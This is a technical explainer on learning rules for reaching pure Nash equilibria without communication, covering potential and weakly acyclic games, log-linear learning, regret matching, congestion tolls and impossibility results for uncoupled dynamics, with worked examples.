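# Learning pure Nash equilibria without communication: log-linear learning, regret matching and related rules

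## The problem, the players' information and the kinds of game

Learning in games is the part of game theory that deals with players who face the same situation repeatedly and adjust their actions by some rule. Economists study such rules to find out how people could arrive at an equilibrium that nobody has worked out for them. Engineers study them because a team of robots, a sensor network or a set of data routers often has to coordinate without a central computer. Marden (2007), in *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control*, treats the design of a simple rule for each machine as a way to achieve this coordination.

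Commuting by car is an everyday example. Each morning every driver picks a route, the travel time depends on how many others picked the same roads, and by evening the driver knows only how long their own trip took. Drivers cannot agree in advance on who goes where. *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) reports a laboratory experiment on this situation, in which groups of 18 people chose repeatedly between a main road and a side road with less capacity. In one version they learned only their own travel time, and in the other they learned the times on both roads. With 12 cars on the main road and 6 on the side road, nobody could save time by switching. Any 12 of the 18 drivers can be the ones on the main road, so there are 18,564 such arrangements, and the drivers have to end up in one of them without discussing it.

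### Stage games and equilibria

The stage game is the one-shot game that the players repeat every round. It consists of the players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. An action profile is a list of one action for each player. For example, in the A/B game, a small coordination game, two players each choose A or B. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff, and the second is player 2's.

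| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 40, 40 | 30, 10 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 10, 30 | 50, 50 |

The profile AB means that player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B.

A pure Nash equilibrium is an action profile in which no player gains by changing only their own action. The A/B game has two, AA and BB. A player who switches alone lowers their payoff from 40 to 10 at AA and from 50 to 30 at BB. AB is not an equilibrium, because player 1 would gain 20 by moving to B and player 2 would gain 30 by moving to A. The same is true of BA with the players' roles swapped.

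Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability, and each player draws an action independently. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their average payoff by changing strategy alone. The A/B game has one in which each player chooses A with probability 0.4. Either action then gives a player an average payoff of 34, so neither player has a reason to change. The players choose different actions in 48% of rounds, and both get a lower average payoff than at either pure equilibrium.

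Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomize, but some games have no pure one. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always do better by turning their coin over. A learning rule can therefore reach a pure equilibrium only in a game that has one, which is usually ensured by restricting the kind of game.

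### Games with a potential

The narrowest kind is the identical-interest game, in which all players' payoffs are equal in every profile. A profile with the highest common payoff is a pure equilibrium, because no player can get more in any other profile.

An exact potential game keeps the useful part of this and drops the requirement that payoffs be equal. It has a single function φ of the action profile, the potential, whose change equals the payoff change of any player who alone switches action. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except player i. Then for every player i, every pair of that player's actions aᵢ and a′ᵢ, and every a₋ᵢ,

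uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = φ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

To find the potential for the A/B game, we can set φ(AB) = 0, since only differences matter. Player 2 gains 30 by moving from AB to AA, so φ(AA) = 30. Player 1 gains 20 by moving from AB to BB, so φ(BB) = 20. Player 1 loses 30 by moving from AA to BA, so φ(BA) = 0. We can check these values with the remaining move, from BA to BB, which raises player 2's payoff from 30 to 50 and the potential by the same amount, from 0 to 20. Many games fail this kind of check and have no exact potential.

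Every finite potential game has a pure Nash equilibrium. Suppose players start at any profile and switch actions one at a time, each only when the switch raises their own payoff. Every switch raises the potential by as much as it raises that player's payoff, so the players can never return to a profile they have left. Since there are finitely many profiles, the switching must stop, and it can stop only where no player has an improving switch, which is a pure equilibrium. This proof doesn't give a useful bound on the number of switches. With N players and A actions each, there are A^N profiles, and the proof doesn't rule out a path that visits a large part of them.

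The equilibria of a potential game are thus its peaks, the profiles where no player can raise the potential by switching alone. The profile with the highest potential, the potential maximiser, is always a peak, but there may be lower peaks where players can get stuck. In the A/B game, AA and BB are both peaks.

### Two meanings of "efficient"

AA maximises the potential, with 30 against 20 for BB. BB has the larger total payoff, 100 against 80, and both players prefer it. Much of the literature calls the potential maximiser the "efficient" equilibrium, which here means AA, although the everyday sense of the word suggests BB.

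Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, define the term this way and justify it on the condition that the potential is aligned with social welfare, so that the two rise together. Identical-interest games meet this condition because the common payoff is itself a potential. In the paper's two-player example, which shows that equilibria can differ in potential, the equilibrium with the higher potential also has the higher total payoff (7 against 5).

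The condition fails in the A/B game. Each player's payoff is the potential plus an amount that depends only on the other player's action: 10 if the other plays A, 30 if the other plays B. The potential is 30 at AA, 20 at BB and 0 at the other two outcomes, so each player gets 40 at AA and 50 at BB. Playing B instead of A gives the other player an extra 20, but a player who looks only at their own gains from switching has no reason to count it, and the potential leaves it out for the same reason. The potential reflects the 30 a player loses by switching alone from AA and the 20 they lose by switching alone from BB, but not what the two would gain by moving together from AA to BB. The word "efficient" therefore needs a qualifier to show whether it means the potential maximiser or the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

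### Weakly acyclic games

Some games have no potential and still let players find their way to a pure equilibrium. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every action profile, *some* sequence of single-player improvements ends at a pure Nash equilibrium. Potential games qualify, because there every sequence does. Marden, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*, give a small example that is weakly acyclic and has no potential:

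| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays M** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays U** | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 1, 1 |

From (M, L), player 2 gains by moving to C, then player 1 by moving to D, then player 2 by moving back to L, and then player 1 by moving back to M, which completes a cycle. A potential would have to rise with each of these four moves and still return to its original value, so this game has no potential. The players can still leave the cycle at (M, C), where player 1 can raise its payoff from 0 to 0.1 by moving to U. Player 2 then moves to R, and both earn 1 at the game's only pure equilibrium.

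The escape depends on player 1 accepting a gain of 0.1 when switching to D would gain 1. If the players move one at a time from (M, L) and always take the best reply, they cycle forever. A learning rule for weakly acyclic games may therefore have to let players take small improvements, or make occasional mistakes, to be sure of escaping such cycles. Weakly acyclic games are still a large class. According to *Schedulers, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games*, they include every game in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves, even though best-reply improvements can cycle in those games.

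### What each player can observe

Learning rules also differ in the information they require, and Marden sorts them into three levels.

With full information, a player knows their own payoff function and sees what everyone did in every past round. In fictitious play, a classic rule that needs this information, each player counts how often every other player has chosen each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. To use it, a commuter choosing a route would need to know which route every other driver in town took each day.

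At the next level, players can't see other players' actions but learn their own counterfactual payoffs, which are what they would have earned this round from each action they didn't take (Marden calls these "virtual payoffs"). In the A/B game, if player 1 plays A against B, they receive 30 and also learn that they would have earned 50 by playing B. A traffic service that reports the times on all routes gives drivers nearly this information, but the reported time on the other road leaves out the delay that the driver's own car would have added.

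Payoff-only rules, also called completely uncoupled, use the least information, only the player's own past actions and the resulting payoffs. The commuter with a watch and no radio has only this information. Suppose player 1 plays A and gets 40, then plays A again and gets 30. Without knowing the payoff table, player 1 cannot tell whether the other player changed actions or the measurement was noisy. Marden and colleagues point out that payoffs would be hard to interpret even without noise, because all the players are experimenting at the same time.

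None of the three levels includes the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, call a rule uncoupled when a player's moves do not depend on the other players' payoff functions. This restriction alone limits what a rule can guarantee.

In their original forms, log-linear learning and regret matching both need counterfactual payoffs. In each round of log-linear learning, one randomly chosen player compares what each of their actions would earn against the others' current actions, and chooses better-paying actions with higher probability. Maddux and colleagues call this "full-information feedback", but the player needs only the list of payoffs, which is less than Marden's full information. For regret matching, Hart and Mas-Colell assumed in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* that players know their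 own payoff table and the whole history of play. But the rule uses that knowledge only to work out how much more another action would have earned, so a player who receives the counterfactual payoffs directly can also run it.

Payoff-only versions came later. Marden and Shamma (2012) presented one for log-linear learning in *Revisiting log-linear learning*. Hart and Mas-Colell developed "modified regret matching" in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* for players who do not even know how many others there are; the working-paper version of their first article had already offered a similar variation. These algorithms differ from the originals and have their own settings and theorems. The claim that "regret matching needs only payoffs" is true of the modified rule.

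### Markov chains

If the players' rule depends only on the last action profile, then play is a Markov chain whose states are the action profiles. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. A rule with more memory also gives a Markov chain if the state includes whatever the players remember.

Suppose that in each round of the A/B game one player, chosen at random, plays the best reply to the other's current action with probability 0.9 and the other action with probability 0.1. From AA, the players stay put with probability 0.9 and otherwise move to AB or BA. From AB, they move to AA or BB with probability 0.45 each and stay with probability 0.1. In the long run they spend 45% of rounds at AA, 45% at BB and 5% at each of the other two profiles, wherever they started. These shares are called the stationary distribution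 because if the four profiles have these probabilities in one round, they have them again in the next. A finite chain has exactly one stationary distribution, and approaches it from any start, if it can get from every state to every other and its returns to a state are not limited to multiples of some interval longer than one round. The mixing time is the number of rounds the chain needs to come within a chosen error of that distribution.

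AA and BB have equal shares because this rule makes mistakes equally frequent, regardless of how much they lower the player's payoff. Log-linear learning makes mistakes rarer the more they lower the payoff, which increases AA's share.

If the probability of a mistake is zero, AA and BB become absorbing states, which the players never leave, and there is more than one stationary distribution. From AB, the players stay at BB forever if player 1 is randomly picked to move first and switches to B, or at AA if player 2 is picked and switches to A.

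### Four things "convergence" can mean

In the strictest sense, play settles permanently. With probability one, the players play a pure equilibrium in every round from some point on, which Hart and Mas-Colell call "almost sure convergence of play" in their 2006 article. The error-free rule above does this in the A/B game. The round at which this starts is random, and a player who sees only their own payoffs cannot be sure that it has started.

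Under a rule that never stops experimenting, play cannot settle, but the players can still be at equilibrium in most rounds. The payoff-only theorems of Marden and colleagues show that, for any probability below one, a small enough rate of experimentation puts the players at a pure equilibrium with at least that probability in every sufficiently late round. How small the rate must be depends on the number of players. If 18 drivers each experiment independently in 1% of rounds, all of them stick to their usual route in 83% of rounds. With 100 drivers the figure is 37%. The players also need not stay at the same equilibrium. Under the rule with mistakes, for example, they spend equal time at AA and BB.

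Convergence of average play is weaker still, because only the frequencies over the whole history approach a limit. For example, the players in the A/B game could repeat a ten-round cycle forever, with four rounds at AB, four at BA and two at BB. Each player chooses A in 40% of rounds, exactly as in the mixed equilibrium, but the two choose different actions in eight rounds out of ten. Player 1 earns an average of 26 a round, but would have earned 34 by playing either action every time against the same moves.

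Counting whole profiles, rather than each player's actions separately, reveals this pattern. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that under regret matching these joint frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over action profiles under which a player who learns only their own part of the drawn profile has no reason to depart from it. A coarse correlated equilibrium meets a weaker condition, that no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The frequencies may approach either set and still keep drifting instead of settling at one point. In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, the mean numbers of commuters on the two roads were close to equilibrium, but the numbers fluctuated until the end of the sessions.

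Finally, the players' mixed strategies may converge, meaning that the probabilities they use in each round approach a Nash equilibrium. When the limit is a pure equilibrium, the probability of any other action falls to zero, but the players may still never settle on the equilibrium. For example, if a player departs from the equilibrium action in round t with probability 1/t, independently each round, the departures become rarer but never stop. They would eventually stop if the probability were 1/t².

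## Checking that a game has a potential, or giving it one

Most theorems about learning rules restrict the stage game, usually by assuming that it has a potential or is weakly acyclic, so anyone choosing a rule has to check the game first. If the payoffs are given, this can be checked by calculation. If a designer can set them, as with robots' payoffs or road tolls, the designer can often give the game a potential.

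### The four-step test

*Potential Games* (Monderer and Shapley, 1996) proves that checking short cycles is enough to determine whether a game has an exact potential. Each cycle involves two players with two actions each, while everyone else's actions stay fixed. The first player switches actions, then the second does, then the first switches back, then the second switches back. The game has an exact potential if and only if, in every such cycle, the four changes in the payoff of the player who moves sum to zero.

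The A/B game has only one cycle. From AA, player 1 moves to B and loses 30, player 2 moves to B and gains 20, player 1 moves back to A and loses 20, and player 2 moves back and gains 30. The sum is −30 + 20 − 20 + 30 = 0, so the game has a potential. The three-by-three game with actions M, D, U and L, C, R has a cycle of four moves that each give the mover 1, so the sum is 4 and the game has no potential.

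The sum must be zero in a potential game because the potential returns to its starting value at the end of the cycle. The converse holds because longer cycles can be built from four-step ones. If all the four-step cycles sum to zero, the total payoff change between two profiles is the same along every path, and this total is the difference in potential. The number of four-step cycles grows quickly with the size of the game, and a game with ten players and two actions each already has 11,520.

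The test also depends on the units of payoff. If we double player 2's payoffs in the A/B game, the sum becomes −30 + 40 − 20 + 60 = 50 and the game fails the test, although nobody's best replies have changed. Such a game has a *weighted* potential, meaning it passes the test once each player's payoffs are multiplied by a suitable positive constant. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, point out that this rescaling does not affect rules that follow best replies but does change log-linear learning, which responds to the size of a loss.

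### Congestion games

Some games have a potential because of their structure, and nobody needs to check their cycles. In a congestion game, players choose resources such as road segments, and the cost of each resource depends only on how many players use it. Rosenthal found the potential for these games. If n_r players use resource r, and each of them pays c_r(k) when there are k users, then

φ = −Σ_r [c_r(1) + c_r(2) + … + c_r(n_r)].

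Suppose three drivers choose between a main road, where the trip takes 10 minutes times the number of drivers on it, and a side road, where it always takes 25 minutes. The table gives the sum without its minus sign, so the potential is highest where the sum is lowest.

| Drivers on main road | Time on main road | Time on side road | Rosenthal's sum | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25 | 75 | 75 |
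| 1 | 10 | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 55 | 65 |
| 3 | 30 | – | 60 | 90 |

When a second driver joins the main road, that driver's own time falls from 25 to 20 minutes, and the sum falls by the same 5 minutes, from 60 to 55. The two changes are always equal, because switching roads removes the driver's old cost from the sum and adds the new one. The sum is lowest with two drivers on the main road, which is the equilibrium. Total travel time is lowest with only one driver there, and is 5 minutes higher at the potential maximiser.

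The formula requires the delay on a road to depend only on the number of users. If a lorry delays others more than a car does, the designer has to use the four-step test instead.

### Testing for weak acyclicity

A game that fails the four-step test may still be weakly acyclic. You can check this by marking every pure equilibrium, then marking every profile from which one player can improve by moving to a marked profile, and repeating that second step until nothing new can be marked. The game is weakly acyclic if every profile ends up marked. This check uses only the direction of each payoff change, so the payoff units don't matter.

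In the three-by-three game, we first mark the equilibrium (U, R). We then mark the four other profiles in its row and column, since one improving move leads from each of them to (U, R). Next we mark (M, C), because player 1 gains 0.1 by moving to U, which leads to the marked profile (U, C). Following the cycle backwards from (M, C), we mark (M, L), (D, L) and (D, C) in turn. All nine profiles are now marked, so the game passes.

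Having a pure equilibrium is not enough to pass. Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Better Response Paths and Weakly Acyclic Games*, give this example:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Both players would like to be at (T, L), but improving moves from the four bottom-right profiles only cycle among those four. The players could escape if a dissatisfied player were willing to try any action. At (M, C), player 2 is not playing a best reply and could try L. Player 1 would then want to move to T.

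Yongacoglu and colleagues use this idea to define a larger class, the generalised weakly acyclic games. Players who are playing a best reply stay put, and the others may switch to any action, including a worse one. A game belongs to the class if such moves can lead from every profile to a pure equilibrium. The paper proves that these are exactly the games in which players reach a pure equilibrium with probability one, from any start, if those not playing a best reply choose at random. Every two-player game with a strict pure equilibrium, where each player would lose by switching, belongs to the class. Ties can put a game outside it, as in the paper's two-player example, where the only pure equilibrium is not strict and cannot be reached from four of the nine profiles. With three or more players, the known sufficient condition is much more demanding. However we fix the actions of some of the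 players, the game among the rest must have exactly one pure equilibrium, and it must be strict.

### Paying players their marginal contribution

A designer who sets the payoffs can start from a global objective W, such as the value of the area that a group of cameras covers. Each player's payoff is then the difference that the player makes to it:

uᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(a without player i).

The second term does not depend on player i's action, so it cancels when player i switches alone, and player i's payoff changes by exactly as much as W.

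This proves that W is an exact potential. *Potential Games Design Using Local Information* (Li, He and colleagues, 2018) states the general fact behind the proof, which is that a game has a potential if and only if each player's payoff is the potential plus a term that the player's own action cannot affect.

For example, let two cameras each watch area X, worth 10, or area Y, worth 4. A second camera on the same area adds nothing. If cameras on the same area split its value, both watch X and get 5, since moving to Y would pay only 4. The total is 10, and nobody watches Y. Marginal contributions give these payoffs instead:

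| | Camera 2 watches X | Camera 2 watches Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera 1 watches X** | 0, 0 | 10, 4 |
| **Camera 1 watches Y** | 4, 10 | 0, 0 |

When both cameras watch X, either one gains 4 by moving to Y, and the value covered also rises by 4, from 10 to 14. The two equilibria are the profiles that cover both areas.

### Tolls and Braess's paradox

Tolls apply the same idea to congestion games. Marden and colleagues set the toll on a road with k users at

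t(k) = (k − 1)[c(k) − c(k − 1)],

which is the extra delay that one driver causes the other k − 1. Time plus toll then equals k·c(k) − (k − 1)·c(k − 1), the amount by which the kth driver raises the total travel time on the road. Adding these amounts up, as in Rosenthal's sum, gives the total travel time itself, so its negative becomes the potential. In the example with three drivers, the toll on the main road is 0 for one user, 10 for two and 20 for three. A second driver would now pay 20 + 10 = 30 there and prefers the side road at 25, so the drivers stay at the arrangement with the lowest total, 60 minutes.

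Marden and colleagues tested the tolls in a simulation of Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone slower. They sent 1,000 vehicles through a network with an upper and a lower route. The upper route starts with a congestible road, which takes k/1000 units of time when k vehicles use it, and ends with a road that always takes 1. The lower route has the same two kinds of road in reverse order, and a link that takes no time joins the two midpoints. At equilibrium, every vehicle uses both congestible roads and the link, so each trip takes 2 and the total is 2,000. If half the vehicles took each route, each trip would take 1.5 and the total would be 1,500.

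The simulated drivers knew only their own costs. In each round, a driver had a 0.25% chance of trying a random route, and adopted it if it cost less than the driver's usual route had. Over 10,000 rounds without tolls, the number of vehicles on each congestible road approached 1,000. With tolls, it settled around 500, and total travel time fell to about 1,500.

The tolls equalise time plus toll across routes, but travel times still differ. A driver who uses both congestible roads travels for about 1 unit and pays about 1 in tolls, while one who avoids both travels for 2 and pays nothing. Closing the free link would also reduce the total to 1,500, but someone would first have to work out which road to close, whereas the toll formula applies to any congestion game. The network is an easy case, chosen because its equilibrium is simple to identify, and the paper leaves the speed of convergence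 as an open question.

### Poor equilibria and missing information

If W is the potential, the best profile is an equilibrium, but worse equilibria may remain, as Marden and colleagues warn about their tolls. Suppose camera 1 can watch X, worth 10, or Y, now worth 8, while camera 2 can watch X or a third area Z, worth 1. If camera 1 watches X and camera 2 watches Z, the total is 11, and this is an equilibrium because neither gains by moving alone. If camera 1 watches Y and camera 2 watches X, the total is 18. The designer therefore still needs a learning rule that favours the profile with the highest potential.

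If the payoffs are fixed, even the potential maximiser can be arbitrarily bad for the players. In the A/B game, each player gets 30 on top of the potential when the other plays B. If we raise this to 1,000, each player gets 1,020 at BB and still gets 40 at AA. This doesn't change what either player gains by switching alone, so AA remains the potential maximiser. If a designer could instead give each player the sum of both players' original payoffs (with the 30), each would get 80 at AA, 100 at BB and 40 otherwise. BB would then have the highest potential, although AA would still be an equilibrium.

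Marginal contributions also require information about the other players. A camera must either observe which areas the others are watching or receive its payoff from something that calculates it. Li and colleagues examine when a given objective can be the potential of a game in which each player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. For each player, the objective must split into a part that involves only the player and its neighbours and a part that the player can't affect. Such a split is impossible if, for example, two cameras that can't communicate might cover the same area.

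The condition is a system of linear equations for each player, with one equation per action profile. In the paper's example, three robots with nine positions each must gather at one point, which already gives 729 equations per robot. The example is easy because the objective is the number of robots at that point, so each robot's contribution depends only on its own position and no robot needs information about the others.

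### Games close to a potential game

Measured or estimated payoffs will rarely pass the four-step test exactly. Candogan and colleagues measure the distance d between two games as the largest difference between what any player would gain from a switch in one game and from the same switch in the other. Finding the closest potential game is then a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves reliably.

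With two players and two actions each, the four-step test gives the distance directly. Suppose player 1 gets 54 instead of 50 at BB in the A/B game. The sum around the cycle is then −30 + 20 − 24 + 30 = −4. To bring it to zero with the smallest changes, we add 1 to each of the four steps, so d = 1.

If players move one at a time and always improve, they eventually stay among profiles where no player can gain more than d·h by switching. Here h is the number of action profiles, and d is the most that a player's gain from switching can differ between the real game and the potential game. If the players keep cycling, the movers' gains around the cycle sum to zero in the potential game, so in the real game they sum to at most d times the cycle's length, and that length is at most h. Each mover's gain is positive, so no single gain can exceed the total.

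Under log-linear learning, every stochastically stable profile has a potential within 4d(h − 1) of the maximum in the nearby potential game, and no player can gain more than 4dh by deviating from it. In the altered A/B game, these bounds are 12 and 16. They rule out AB and BA, where some player could gain at least 24, but they do not show which of AA and BB is stochastically stable, because the potentials of those two profiles differ by only 8. At a fixed β, the long-run share of each profile differs from its share in the nearby potential game by at most βd(h − 1).

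The factor h makes these guarantees weak in larger games. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 profiles, so even d = 0.1 allows gains of about 102 under the first bound. *Asymmetric Network Games* (2025) extends the approach to continuous actions and gives two learning algorithms that reach approximate equilibria in a broad class of network games.

Weakly acyclic games lack this protection against small errors. Candogan and colleagues give a two-player game in which improving moves always lead to the only pure equilibrium, BB, where player 1 earns slightly more than 0. If that payoff falls slightly below 0, player 1 prefers to leave BB, and the players cycle forever through all four profiles. At one of these profiles, a player could gain 2 by switching actions, however small the payoff change was. The original game is weakly acyclic but far from any potential game, since its four-step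 sum is close to 4.

In practice, learning often succeeds well beyond what the bounds guarantee. In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) score games from 0, for those with no potential part, such as matching pennies, to 1, for exact potential games. They generated a million random games of each size and tested a rule that gradually shifts probability towards actions with higher payoffs. The rule rarely converged in games that scored below 0.4 and mostly converged in those above 0.6. The pattern also held in auctions. All-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids, scored very low, and the rule did not converge in them. It did converge in first-price and second-price auctions, which scored much higher.

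These thresholds are empirical and come from a rule that uses the average payoff of every action, so they may not carry over to payoff-only rules. Random games also score lower on average as players or actions are added, so judging a large game by a small version of it is risky.

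## Which guarantees a learning rule can offer

For some classes of games and some limits on players' information, no learning rule can guarantee certain kinds of convergence, so it helps to know which guarantees are possible before choosing a rule.

The guarantees below apply to uncoupled rules, which do not use the other players' payoff functions, and to payoff-only rules, which do not use their actions either. Without these limits the problem would be trivial, because players who knew all the payoffs could each compute the same equilibrium and play it immediately.

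### Smooth adjustment without randomness

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) study players who adjust their mixed strategies continuously and deterministically. Each player's adjustment depends smoothly on everyone's current mixed strategies and on that player's own payoff function. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no such process converges to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. They count a process as convergent only if small disturbances near the equilibrium also die out exponentially.

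One version of the proof uses a game by James Jordan in which three players each have two actions. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays each action with probability 0.5.

Suppose player 1 drifts to 0.51 while the others stay at 0.5. These strategies are the equilibrium of a slightly different game in which only player 3's payoffs have changed. For the process to converge in that game, player 1 must stay at 0.51. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled process player 1 also stays at 0.51 in the original game. The same argument applies to the other two players, so no player corrects their own drift. Disturbances can die out only if the players' reactions to their own drift add up to a negative number. This sum is the trace of the matrix that describes all their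 reactions, and here it is zero.

The proof doesn't assume that players try to raise their payoffs, so the obstacle is their lack of information about each other's payoffs rather than a poor choice of objective. The theorem still allows rules that use randomness and memory. It also allows rules that work in particular classes of games, such as two-player potential games, where knowing the class already tells a player something about the other's payoffs.

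### Why one remembered round is not enough

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) let players choose at random in separate rounds. Each player knows their own payoff function and sees everyone's actions. The rule must not change with the round number, since players could otherwise use the first rounds to reveal their payoffs through their actions. A designer who programs all the robots in a team could allow this, but the robots would then be communicating through their actions.

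If players remember only the last round, no uncoupled rule of this kind reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. The proof uses this game, whose only pure equilibrium is (Z, Z):

| | Player 2 plays X | Player 2 plays Y | Player 2 plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays X** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays Y** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays Z** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

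Player 1 is playing a best reply at (X, Z). We could change player 2's payoffs so that (X, Z) became the only pure equilibrium, and player 1 would then have to repeat X forever. Player 1's rule uses only their own payoffs and the last profile, which are the same in both games, so player 1 must repeat X in the original game too. The same reasoning applies to any player in this game who is playing a best reply.

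At every profile, at least one player is playing a best reply and so stays put, which means the two players can never switch to Z together. If one player is playing Z, the other also stays put, because all three actions pay 1 against Z and any of them is a best reply. The players therefore never reach (Z, Z) from any other profile.

The example depends on ties. In two-player games without ties, remembering one round is enough, because the rule for generalised weakly acyclic games (repeat a best reply, otherwise choose at random) works. A second example in the article shows that with three players, one round is not always enough even without ties. Such failures seem to be rare. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* that in all but a small fraction of tie-free games with a pure equilibrium, best-reply moves can lead from any non-equilibrium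 profile to every pure equilibrium. Simple uncoupled rules therefore succeed in nearly all of these games.

### The two-round rule

Hart and Mas-Colell's two-round rule removes the exceptions by having players remember one more round. A player repeats their action if the last two profiles were identical and the action was a best reply, and otherwise picks each action with equal probability. In every game that has a pure equilibrium, the players reach one with probability one and stay there.

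Play in the A/B game might start AB, BB, BA, BA, AA, AA. BB has come up only once, so neither player deliberately repeats it. After BA repeats, both players see that they would earn more by switching, so they randomise again. After AA repeats, both are playing a best reply, so they play A forever.

In this game, each round draws one of the four profiles with equal probability until AA or BB comes up twice in a row, which takes ten rounds on average. AA and BB are equally likely to be the final outcome, so the rule does not favour the profile with the higher potential or the one with the higher total payoff.

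The general proof follows the same steps. From any position that is not a repeated equilibrium, the players have a positive chance of playing a pure equilibrium and repeating it within three rounds. They have infinitely many such chances, so they eventually succeed.

The guarantee does not limit how long convergence takes. With 18 commuters and two roads, there are 262,144 profiles, of which 18,564 are equilibria. The commuters have to draw the same equilibrium twice in a row, which takes about 3.7 million rounds on average, or roughly 10,000 years at one trip a day. They would also have to see which road each of the others took.

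For games without a pure equilibrium, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who remember enough rounds can make the frequencies of play converge to an approximate mixed equilibrium. However, players who remember only a fixed number of recent rounds cannot guarantee that their mixed strategies also converge. For example, player 1 may have the same payoffs in two games, one where the only equilibrium is the pure profile a and one where everyone must mix in equilibrium. If all the remembered rounds show a, player 1 should play their part of a almost surely in the first game but not in the second, and cannot tell the games apart. Players can avoid this problem if they can store a strategy that passed their test and stop updating their memory.

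### What players can learn from payoffs alone

The two-round rule requires players to see whether a profile has repeated. To see why this matters, suppose players 1 and 2 play the A/B game when player 3 goes left and matching pennies when player 3 goes right. Player 3 always earns 0. All the pure equilibria require player 3 to go left. Swapping left and right gives a second game, whose pure equilibria all require player 3 to go right. Under a payoff-only rule, player 3 sees only zeros in both games, so no such rule can make player 3 go left in most rounds of the first and right in most rounds of the second. Under the two-round rule, player 3 would see the others' actions changing and would keep randomising.

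Excluding such games, where tiny random changes to player 3's payoffs would remove the problem, does not make the guarantee possible. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proves that no payoff-only rule makes play settle at a pure equilibrium with probability one, even if it only has to do so in almost all games that have one.

In the A/B game, for example, player 1 knows after many rounds that A sometimes yields 40 and sometimes 30, and that B sometimes yields 10 and sometimes 50. If the 40 and the 10 came against the same action of player 2, A is the best reply to that action, but if the 40 and the 50 came against the same action, B is the best reply to it. Player 1 can switch actions to find out, but player 2 may have switched in the same round.

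A payoff-only rule can still keep the players at a pure equilibrium in, say, 99% of rounds, because players who never settle permanently can correct such mistakes later by experimenting. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) reviews which games allow this. Trial-and-error learning, in which a player's "mood" determines how readily they experiment, can achieve any chosen share of rounds at equilibrium below 100% in all two-player games with a pure equilibrium. With more players, the game must also be interdependent, meaning that any group of players can always affect the payoff of someone outside it. Player 3's constant payoff violates this condition.

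*Completely Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (Babichenko, 2010), an earlier working paper, shows for almost all games that the share cannot in general rise to 100% over time if players have finite memory. A designer with such players has to pick a target share and accept that some experimentation will never stop.

There are two other ways around the impossibility. One is to accept approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small δ by deviating. Babichenko gives a payoff-only rule that converges to these with probability one. Players can still experiment occasionally at an approximate equilibrium. If both players in the A/B game play A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, for example, neither can gain more than 0.3 on average by changing strategy. The other way is to give players slightly more information. According to Talebi, Babichenko also proves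 that play can settle at a pure equilibrium in all games without ties if each player knows the number of players or has an index number. With index numbers, for example, players could take turns experimenting while the others keep their actions fixed.

### How long any uncoupled rule must take

The two-round rule is slow because it searches blindly, but no uncoupled rule can be fast in every game. Hart and Mansour (2010) prove this in *How Long to Equilibrium?* by counting the bits that players must exchange through their actions. A player with two actions conveys at most one bit per round.

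The conference version, *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (2007), uses a game in which n players with two actions each form two teams, and each team has a private list of action profiles. At a profile on their team's list, all members earn 2, the highest payoff. At any other profile, two members of the team play matching pennies, so one of them wants to move. A profile is therefore a pure equilibrium exactly when it is on both lists. In the worst case, the teams must exchange 2ⁿ bits to find out whether their lists overlap. Ten players therefore need at least 103 rounds, and 30 need almost 36 million.

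In this construction, the players must also recognise when no pure equilibrium exists. The problem remains hard without this requirement, because Hart and Mansour also prove a bound that grows like 2^(n/2) for games with four actions per player in which every sequence of improving moves ends at a pure equilibrium. This class contains the exact potential games but is much larger, so the bound does not show that exact potential games are hard. Finding the potential maximiser, rather than any pure equilibrium, is a separate problem with its own hardness results.

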